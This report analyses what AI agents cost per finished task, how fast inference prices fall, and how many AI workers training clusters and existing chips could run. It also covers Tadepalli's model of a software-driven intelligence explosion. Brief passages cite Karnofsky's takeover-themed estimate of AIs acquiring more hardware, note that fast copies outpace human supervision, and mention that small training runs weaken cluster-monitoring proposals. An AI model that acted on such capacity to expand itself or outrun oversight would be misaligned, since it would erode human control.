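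The time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, about 7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Agents' time horizons may not get easier to measure either. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of the newest models are getting harder to measure.

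### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) mainly responds to another essay by Ord, on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), but it also discusses his hourly costs. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that customers pay for those steps on every use. It objects that Ord looked only at models that were state of the art when they came out, so his figures leave out how cheap the same ability becomes later.

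Its example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. To reach that score, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December 2025. Each of the newer model's tokens cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

Epoch AI estimated that the cost of having AI do a given task generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster rate.

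The evidence since then mostly supports Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games. Limited evidence suggests similar progress in speed on long computer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

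Ord and Epoch AI agree that a new ability can be very expensive at first and gets cheaper with time, but they disagree about whether the wait for a lower price is getting longer. If an ability first costs R times what a person charges, and its price falls by a factor F each year, it matches the human price after ln R / ln F years. With R = 10 and F = 10, that takes one year. If F stays at 10, the wait gets longer only if R rises from one new ability to the next. If R tripled every year, the wait would grow by almost six months a year. Ord's chart is too small to show whether R is rising.

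Ord and Epoch AI's other disagreement is relevant to R. Ord estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference, so future progress would have to come largely from spending more on each task. Epoch AI replies that he read this ratio off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that training methods have probably improved a lot since then.

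Epoch AI also admits that the fall in price might slow. Very small models may never make good general agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones are often brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. A firm that wants to replace an eight-hour job should therefore be cautious about applying a price trend measured on exam questions.

### What a finished task costs

A customer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and someone has to find out which are which. Let a be the cost of one attempt, r the cost of checking it, p the chance of success, and W the cost of having a person do the job. If the agent tries again after every failure, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so

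cost per successful task = (a + r) / p

The agent is cheaper than the person if a + r is less than p × W. The same condition applies if a person takes over after the first failure.

A job that takes a skilled worker eight hours costs $1,200 at $150 an hour, the wage METR (2026) assumes for a junior AI researcher. Suppose an agent attempts the same job in the 200-step run described above, for $43, that it succeeds half the time, and that the worker spends an hour checking each attempt.

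| Case | Cost per successful task |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $386 |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | $309 |
| Success rate of 80% | $241 |
| Checking takes half an hour | $236 |
| Checking takes four hours | $1,286 |
| The worker does the job | $1,200 |

Checking makes up more than three-quarters of the cost in the starting case, so a tenfold fall in token prices saves only 20%. If checking takes longer than about 3.7 hours, the worker is cheaper than the agent. The calculation assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but agents often fail twice for the same reason. If the worker takes over after one failure, the average cost is $793. The calculation also assumes perfect checking. If the checker misses one failure in ten, about 9% of the accepted work is wrong.

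Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more than 1,500 tasks from 55 professions. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 24% of tasks at an average of $3.80 per task, and Claude Fable 5 passed 22% at $15.70. Each successful task therefore cost $16 with GPT-5.5 and $71 with Claude Fable 5. If each attempt also needs half an hour of checking at $150 an hour, those costs rise to $328 and $412, and most of GPT-5.5's relative price advantage disappears. At $328 per success, GPT-5.5 saves money only on jobs that would take a person paid $150 an hour more than about 2.2 hours. The averages also include tasks that an agent may never complete. Claude Fable 5 passed no tasks in the hardest tier, so its cost per success can't be calculated there.

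Capable agents are therefore a better choice than cheap ones. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by simulating teams of human developers and agents. Better agents introduced fewer bugs and needed less supervision, which outweighed their higher token costs. At realistic project speeds, most of the money still went to the human developers.

When an agent leaves work incomplete, fixing it adds to the cost. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the newer models that followed in November met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If fixing such a draft takes two hours, that costs $300, several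 times the price of the tokens in the eight-hour example.

METR has directly measured a break-even point it calls an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. It tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 per run.

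Two of the six models made no real progress. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that went into the contest. That horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. It falls to $120 if a 1% gain takes $1,000 of human labour, and rises to $14,400 if it takes $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR did not test several newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says does more at a lower cost per task.

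Experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments make up 80% of the cost, a tenfold fall in token prices cuts the bill by only 18%. METR thinks a better set-up would waste less on experiments but would not change the horizons dramatically, because agents soon stopped finding improvements.

### From first success to a million copies

How long it takes after an agent first succeeds at a task for it to become cheap enough to run by the million depends on the starting price and how fast that price falls. Prices seem to fall fastest for new abilities. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese article on Roodman's study, reports that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows after two years.

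| Yearly fall in price | Time to become 10 times cheaper | Time to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | 17 months | 34 months |
| 13-fold (Roodman's average) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 75-fold (newly reached abilities) | 6 months | 13 months |

The price fell even faster in one actual case. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

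Running a million of the $43 attempts every working day would cost about $11 billion a year. A tenfold fall in the cost per attempt would bring that to $1.1 billion, which many large companies could afford. At the rates in the table, that fall would take between six and 17 months. It could take longer for agent work, since these rates come largely from short questions and games.

Open-weight models give another measure of the delay. They have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Open-weight models are not necessarily cheap to run, so these gaps are closer to a minimum for the delay.

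Customers can cut the cost of routine jobs sooner by adapting the agent's software to a smaller model. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes an automated way to do this that aims to make agents 90% cheaper. The tests used tasks with clear measures of success, which are also the easiest to check.

Cheaper tokens help much less when a job is too long for the agent. Suppose an agent has an eight-hour horizon and its risk of failure is the same in every hour of work. Its chance of success then halves with every additional eight hours, so on a 32-hour job it succeeds once in 16 attempts on average. If checking each attempt takes four hours, the checks alone cost $9,600 per success, twice the $4,800 a person would charge for the whole job, so the agent would not be worth using even if its tokens were free. A better model with a 32-hour horizon would need two attempts on average, and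 checking them would cost $1,200. If the risk of failure falls as a job goes on, the first agent does somewhat better.

The best model can do many jobs but still costs more to run on them than the results are worth. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think this is already true of Claude Fable 5.2 on many tasks. The largest estimates of how many agents could run at once therefore assume cheaper models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, makes this assumption and gives an upper bound of nearly two billion agents. That bound applies to work that cheap models can already do, which the best models could typically do months earlier.

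## How many AI workers a training cluster could run

A count of operations per token shows how many copies of a model its training cluster could run. For every token, a model with N active weights (the ones it uses for that token) does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2N operations. Inference needs nothing more. In training, the chips must also work backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that this backward pass generally costs twice as much as the forward one, so each training token takes about 6N operations. Training on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and

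tokens the same chips could produce in the same time = 6ND / 2N = 3D

Model size cancels out of the calculation. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, the same chips could produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day.

Epoch AI equates one person's working day with 240,000 tokens, based on the pace of human thought, or with 0.8 to 8 million, based on GPT-5's usage on software tasks. The cluster could therefore run about 1.9 million AI workers by the first measure and 56,000 to 560,000 by the second. The 450 billion tokens also have to cover any new text the model reads, so these counts would halve if agents read one new token for each one they write.

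### Slower chips, longer inputs and reinforcement learning

The calculation assumes that chips do as many operations per second in inference as in training, but they usually do fewer, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that chips reach 30–40% of their rated speed overall but about 10% when they serve customers. If inference runs at a quarter of training speed, the cluster in the example produces about 110 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 470,000 AI workers at 240,000 tokens each, or 14,000 to 140,000 at the higher rates.

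Long inputs are one reason for the low speed. Each running copy stores its context in the chip's memory, next to the model's weights. Dean considers a large inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, which he expected by 2027. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes, and after a reserve for other purposes, 11 terabytes are left for context. If each copy has a context of 20,000 tokens, the chip can hold 440 copies and give each about 45 tokens per second. At 200,000 tokens, it can hold only 44. Each copy still gets about 45 tokens per second, because the chip reads the same amount of data on every pass, so total output falls tenfold. Developers can compress the stored context, so the real loss is probably smaller.

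Reinforcement learning breaks the 6ND rule. The model makes many attempts at a problem, which costs 2N operations per token, and the developer then trains it on some or all of those attempts at 6N per token. The number of training tokens no longer determines the total. A more general formula still works:

tokens the same chips could produce in the same time = C / 2N

where C is all the operations used in training. Dean expected reinforcement learning and other post-training to take up 60% of a leading company's training compute in 2026. In that case the 15 trillion tokens of ordinary training account for only 40% of C, and the chips could produce 7.5D tokens instead of 3D.

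That does not necessarily mean more AI workers. If the developer used 2.5 times as many chips to keep training within 100 days, the count rises 2.5-fold, to 4.7 million at 240,000 tokens each. If it used the original chips for 250 days, they still produce at most 450 billion tokens a day, so the count stays the same. The count depends on the speed of the cluster and the size of the model. The 3D rule gives an estimate when a developer publishes neither.

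### What happens as training runs grow

Larger training runs need larger clusters, but they often produce larger models, which take more compute to run. Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* uses the Chinchilla rule that training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. A model with N weights is then trained on D = 20N tokens, which takes 120N² operations. A hundred times more compute can therefore train a model ten times larger on ten times as many tokens. If training takes the same number of days, the cluster is a hundred times larger and can run ten times as many copies of the model.

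If developers instead keep the model the same size and spend all the extra compute on more training, the number of copies grows in proportion to compute. The table starts from the 1.9 million workers in the example.

| Growth in training compute | Model and data grow equally | Model stays the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.9 million | 19 million |
| 100-fold | 19 million | 190 million |
| 10,000-fold | 190 million | 19 billion |

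After 10,000-fold growth, the two assumptions differ by a factor of 100. Real developers probably fall between them. They have an incentive to keep models small, because they pay for training once and for inference on every use. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times as much training compute lets it get the same quality from a model that needs a tenth of the inference compute, its total falls from 101 units to 20. The saving is largest when the two amounts are very unequal, so Epoch AI expects companies to use roughly similar amounts of compute for each.

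The table also holds tokens per worker constant. Models may need far more tokens for a job when they can first do it than they do later, as the frontier costs of the newest models show. If the first model able to do a job uses 100 times as many tokens as in the table, the cluster could run 19,000 workers instead of 1.9 million.

### Three published estimates

In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, figures he bases on a report that compares AI with the human brain. At that rate, 10^30 operations would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies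 for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Finnveden starts instead from the world's supply of AI chips. He supposes that people would want to use at least a quarter of them to run human-level AI. If those chips had also spent a full year training the model, he estimates they could produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. He calls this a rough lower bound. A model that took less compute to train would be smaller, so the same chips could run more copies of it.

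Dean's forecast describes a leading AI company that uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers at the end of 2027. The summary gives about a million copies, each running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. The detailed table gives 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens, or about 320 words, per second. The summary's total output is therefore about 2.6 times the table's, and the comparison below uses the lower figure.

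| Estimate | Computing power | Copies | AI workers at 0.24 to 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, before corrections | One training cluster | Not specified | 56,000 to 1.9 million |
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's AI chips at the time | 500,000 | 250,000 to 8.3 million |
| Dean | 6% of one company's chips in late 2027 | 600,000 | 2.8 to 93 million |
| Karnofsky | A training run of 10^30 operations | 300 million | Not based on tokens |

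Finnveden and Dean give similar numbers of copies, but Dean's copies produce 11 times as much text because they run faster. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of output unless their speed is also given.

Karnofsky's estimate is so much higher mainly because he assumes a larger training run. His figure for running one copy, 10^14 operations per second, is not especially low. On a model with 450 billion active weights, that would produce about 110 tokens per second, or 3.2 million in an eight-hour day, which is well within Epoch AI's range for software tasks.

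Dean's forecast depends on AI making models much more efficient during 2027. In the forecast, the average model the company runs shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion over the year while becoming far more capable. Dean also assumes the company designs its own inference chips. If neither happened, the same share of the company's computing power would support far fewer copies.

All three counts could rise after training ends. Karnofsky points out that AIs able to do human-level work could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies on each chip. But customers would have to want that much work, and other companies would be bidding for the same chips.

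### More copies or faster ones

A developer can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones, but the fast ones produce less in total. On 1,000 of Dean's hypothetical chips, the two extremes look like this:

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per running model | 1 | 10 |
| Copies sharing each pass through the weights | 440 | 10 |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
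| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | 20 million | 1.35 million |

The fast copies are 30 times faster, but total output is about 15 times lower because the chips must read all 5 terabytes of weights on every pass, whether the pass serves 440 copies or only ten. Spreading the model over even more chips would eventually stop helping, because the chips would spend too much time sending data to one another.

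Running fewer, faster copies makes sense when each step depends on the one before. A million-token chain of reasoning takes over six hours at 45 tokens per second and about 12 minutes at 1,350. Many slow copies would finish first on a job that splits into thousands of separate parts, such as checking a large set of contracts. Some work allows a mix of the two. Finnveden suggests that an AI could split into ten copies to explore ten ideas and then combine the results almost instantly, since a model can read a long text in parallel even though it has to write one token at a time.

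A copy that thinks 50 times faster than a person can't always do the work of 50 people, because it still has to wait a day for the result of a day-long experiment. Dean allows for this by giving 35% of the company's chips to experiments in late 2027 and only 6% to the AI researchers, since more researchers would leave too little computing power for testing their ideas.

Fast copies are also harder to supervise. Finnveden puts human reading speed at about five words per second. The copies Dean describes write about 320, so about 64 people would have to read continuously to get through everything one copy writes.

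### Smaller training runs than expected

Some of these estimates assumed much larger training runs than Anthropic has needed so far. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Dean had projected 4 × 10^27 for the leading company's model of early 2026, at least 40 times as much. The comparison isn't exact, because Kaplan's figure doesn't cover every model and Anthropic's largest may have used more.

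Karnofsky assumes a training run of 10^30 operations, 10,000 times as many as a run of 10^26. If each copy needs as much compute as he estimates, 10^26 operations would be enough to run only about 32,000 copies for a year.

The 3D rule gives a higher figure for a model of this size because it counts what a cluster can produce each day rather than how long a fixed budget lasts. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov responds to Kaplan's disclosure by guessing that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have 450 billion active weights and were trained on 60 tokens per weight, using a cluster equivalent to 25,000 H100s. That comes to 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^25 operations, which the cluster could complete in about 84 days at 40% of its rated speed. At the same speed, it could then produce about 960 billion tokens a day, enough for 4 million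 AI workers at 240,000 tokens each, or 120,000 to 1.2 million at the higher rates. If inference runs at a quarter of the speed of training, the cluster could run only a quarter as many workers.

Nesov had earlier guessed 650 billion active weights and 50,000 H100s. The revision lowers the training cluster's estimated output by only 28%, because it reduces the size of both the model and the cluster. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run 44% more copies of the smaller model than of the larger one.

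A company's total computing hardware far exceeds the cluster used to train one such model. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the 2026 costs Dean projected, 10^26 operations would cost about $75 million, less than 1% of that bill. The rest has to cover serving customers, experiments, failed runs and other models, so this doesn't contradict Epoch AI's argument that training and inference should cost similar amounts. But the cluster that trained a model is now a poor guide to how many copies the developer could run, and the number that cluster could run is closer to a minimum.

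Smaller training runs also let more organisations train capable models. A developer could do 10^26 operations in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity as the AI Index measured it. The LessWrong thread raises the concern that this undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, who attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

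### Whether numbers can replace ability

The number of AI workers matters most if many mediocre ones can do what a few excellent people do. Finnveden thinks they often could, by thinking for much longer, dividing a problem into small pieces, or generating many solutions and picking the best. He therefore expects AI to contribute more than people to AI research while each AI is still worse than a human expert. In a footnote, he adds that this depends on numbers or speed making up for a lack of intelligence. If they don't, he expects people to dominate the research until AI gains the intelligence it lacked and overtakes them by a wide margin.

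Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Standard economic models of research add all researchers together, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power, so raising it is like adding AI workers.

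In Tadepalli's model, research needs many different tasks, and more work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. With L human researchers and unlimited AI workers, research output cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61. Putting that into the model gives these levels of output, as multiples of what the people would produce alone:

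| AI workers per human researcher | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, going from 10 AI workers per researcher to 1,000 adds only about a third to output. If it can do 90%, the same increase raises output 19-fold. So a huge number of AI workers adds little until they can do most of the job. These limits are sensitive to σ. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, where tasks can't substitute for one another at all, they fall to 2 if AI can do half of the tasks and 10 if it can do 90%.

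Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers, which would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. Two conditions have to hold:

1. Each doubling of the total research effort so far must more than double efficiency, so that the number of AI workers on the same chips grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
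2. Each doubling must also more than double the limit that human-only tasks place on research output.

If only the first condition holds, there are more AI workers, but they end up waiting for people. With only the second, AI can do more kinds of work, but developers have to spread the same number of AI workers across them.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. This is a learning curve with research effort in place of cumulative production, and its learning rate is 52%. The estimate for the limit is 3.45 doublings, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, based on METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths. Together, these imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do.

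Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns against reading that as the probability of an intelligence explosion because the data are too poor. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust result. In the main estimate, reducing efficiency by about 6% would put it below the threshold and rule out an explosion.

The efficiency estimate rests largely on token prices. Its main source is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that better algorithms cut the price of reaching a fixed score on science questions about 3.2-fold each year. Tadepalli averages this with slower estimates from training to get about 2.5-fold. Using the 3.2-fold figure alone would raise the 1.07 to 1.36. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the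 other inputs together.

The model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could slow research even if both conditions held. It also still assumes that, within a single task, more workers can make up for lower skill. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as a cheaper way to do that task, so the model may understate what a few exceptional AIs could achieve.

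The same formula applies to work that people have to check. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the effort in a project, only people can do it reliably, and nothing can substitute for it. Then even unlimited AI workers could increase the amount of checked work at most tenfold, unless the firm hired more people to check or accepted unchecked work.

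## How many AI workers the existing chips could run

A company's whole stock of chips is much larger than the cluster that trained any one of its models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's whole stock could run about 7 million AI workers, compared with the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer.

### OpenAI's seven million

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, with about 480,000 serving users and the rest used for training and experiments. It assumed that chips reach only 5–30% of their rated speed in inference, so those serving users could perform about 10^25 operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active weights. At that size, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and the chips could process very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

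Epoch AI also estimated daily token use from ChatGPT traffic. People were sending ChatGPT around 4 billion messages a day. If a message averages 4,000 tokens, and software that calls the models directly adds another quarter, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

If the figure based on messages is right, OpenAI was already using those tokens to serve its customers. It could have used them to run 7 million AI workers only by taking chips away from ChatGPT or research.

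Epoch AI converted tokens to workers using both of its measures of a working day: 240,000 tokens, based on the speed of human thought, and 800,000 to 8 million, based on GPT-5's record on METR's software tasks. 01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) instead assumes an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for 160 hours a month, which comes to 57.6 million tokens a month, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day.

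| Tokens per working day | Basis | AI workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 79 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, low figure | 24 million |
| 2.9 million | An agent writing 100 tokens per second | 6.6 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high figure | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens each worker needs. The highest estimate of that number is 33 times the lowest, while estimates of daily token output differ by a factor of ten. If OpenAI did produce 19 trillion tokens a day, each worker would need 48 million tokens a day at the low end of the range and only 63,000 at the high end. An exact count of OpenAI's chips would therefore narrow the range only a little.

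There may be no single right way to convert tokens into human working time, so the number of AI workers the chips could run depends on the work they are doing. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but it can use up to a million tokens on a bug that takes a programmer an hour.

*Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, uses an older method that doesn't involve tokens. It divides the available computing power by the amount one AI worker would need. If a worker needs as much as a human brain, and the brain does 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's chips could run about 116,000 workers, about one-sixtieth of Epoch AI's median. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain, and current models may need much more or much less computing power than a brain does for the same job.

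### Reading, writing and the world's Blackwell chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a more detailed model of worldwide AI inference. It covers the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. In Epoch's model, all of these chips run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight AI model that uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token.

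A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast an AI model can process input, while the speed at which data moves from memory limits how fast it can generate output.

Suppose a rack of 72 chips serves B users at once, and each supplies 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. In a simplified version of the model, the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user, two-thirds of it for reading the input. Moving the data takes 869 milliseconds for the weights, however many users share them, plus 0.5 milliseconds per user for stored context. The chips can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

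time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

With 100 users, a batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens per second. With 870 users, a batch takes 1,305 milliseconds and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond 870 users, the rack has no spare computing capacity, so adding users slows the service for everyone without increasing total output.

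Racks run slower in practice than their chips' rated speeds imply. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 measured runs of a closely related version of Kimi and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. After these corrections, a rack of the older Blackwell chips generates about 400,000 tokens per second.

Longer inputs greatly reduce a chip's output. They take up more memory and need more arithmetic, part of which grows with the square of the input's length because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones.

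The table gives Epoch AI's results for three input lengths. The numbers of workers are this report's own calculation, based on the METR figures of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Output tokens per day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1,730 trillion | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 518 trillion | 65 to 650 million |
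| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 43 trillion | 5.4 to 54 million |

The top row fits chat better than the work agents do. Coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input per request, and their sessions can reach several hundred thousand. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for such long jobs, reports that they now dominate commercial inference.

But the bottom row is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that the model reads all 128,000 tokens of each request from scratch. In the agent sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded, the chips had already processed and stored more than 95% of the input, which would leave at most 6,400 of the 128,000 tokens to read. 01.me goes to the other extreme and assumes that reading takes no computation, although the chips still have to store the context and fetch it from memory.

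The table also assumes that no Blackwell chip does any training, and it leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power. If half of all AI computing power were used for inference, and other chips were as efficient at it as Blackwell chips, the totals would be 25% higher.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) extends the count to chips produced from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye estimate the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They then multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once.

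The existing chips could run roughly 33 to 167 million agents on the best models. If they ran day and night, each agent would work 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so together they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

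These figures count running hours rather than output, so they can't be compared directly with numbers of AI workers.

### Supply and use

In Epoch AI's May model, inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, in line with the arithmetic speed of the world's chips, while memory speed grows 4.1-fold. Li's later *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic, the usual measure for AI chips, had grown only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from a new Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests.

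The total stock of computing power may soon grow more slowly than the 3.3-fold a year that the AI Index reported. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power manufacturers sell each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year too.

Token use appears to be growing much faster than chip capacity. Epoch AI reports growth of around tenfold a year at Google and cites a similar estimate for all providers from Exponential View, a technology newsletter. If use grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the average token must take about a third as much computing power as it did the year before, or the chips will run out. Customers can achieve part of that reduction by moving to smaller models. Epoch AI expected a "compute crunch" in which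 the price of access to the largest models rises and everyday users move to cheaper ones.

Growth in Google's token processing appears to have slowed. The company reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025. By May 2026 it was processing 1.2 billion per second, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month. That 3.2-fold rise in ten months is equivalent to fourfold a year, slower than the growth Li measured in capacity for agents. The two counts may not cover the same products, and the data come from one company and include many search summaries, so this is only weak evidence that the crunch could be milder than Epoch AI expected.

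Agent use can grow far faster than either figure. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson shows that use by the company's researchers, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. A year at that pace would multiply their use by about 4,000, so it can't last long, but other firms may see a similar burst.

Software engineers alone could use a large part of the supply. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or around a million output tokens per person per day. By the METR figures, that is enough to run between an eighth of an AI worker and slightly more than one per employee.

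The world has about 30 million software engineers, and just under half of them used AI daily in mid-2025. If all those daily users matched the AI usage at Meta or Apple, they would need between 10 and 350 trillion tokens a day. The high figure assumes each user spends $300 a day on Kimi, a cheaper model. The Blackwell chips could supply 43 trillion tokens a day with the longest inputs.

### Who uses the chips

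Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer estimates of the computing power that five leading developers had at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
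| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

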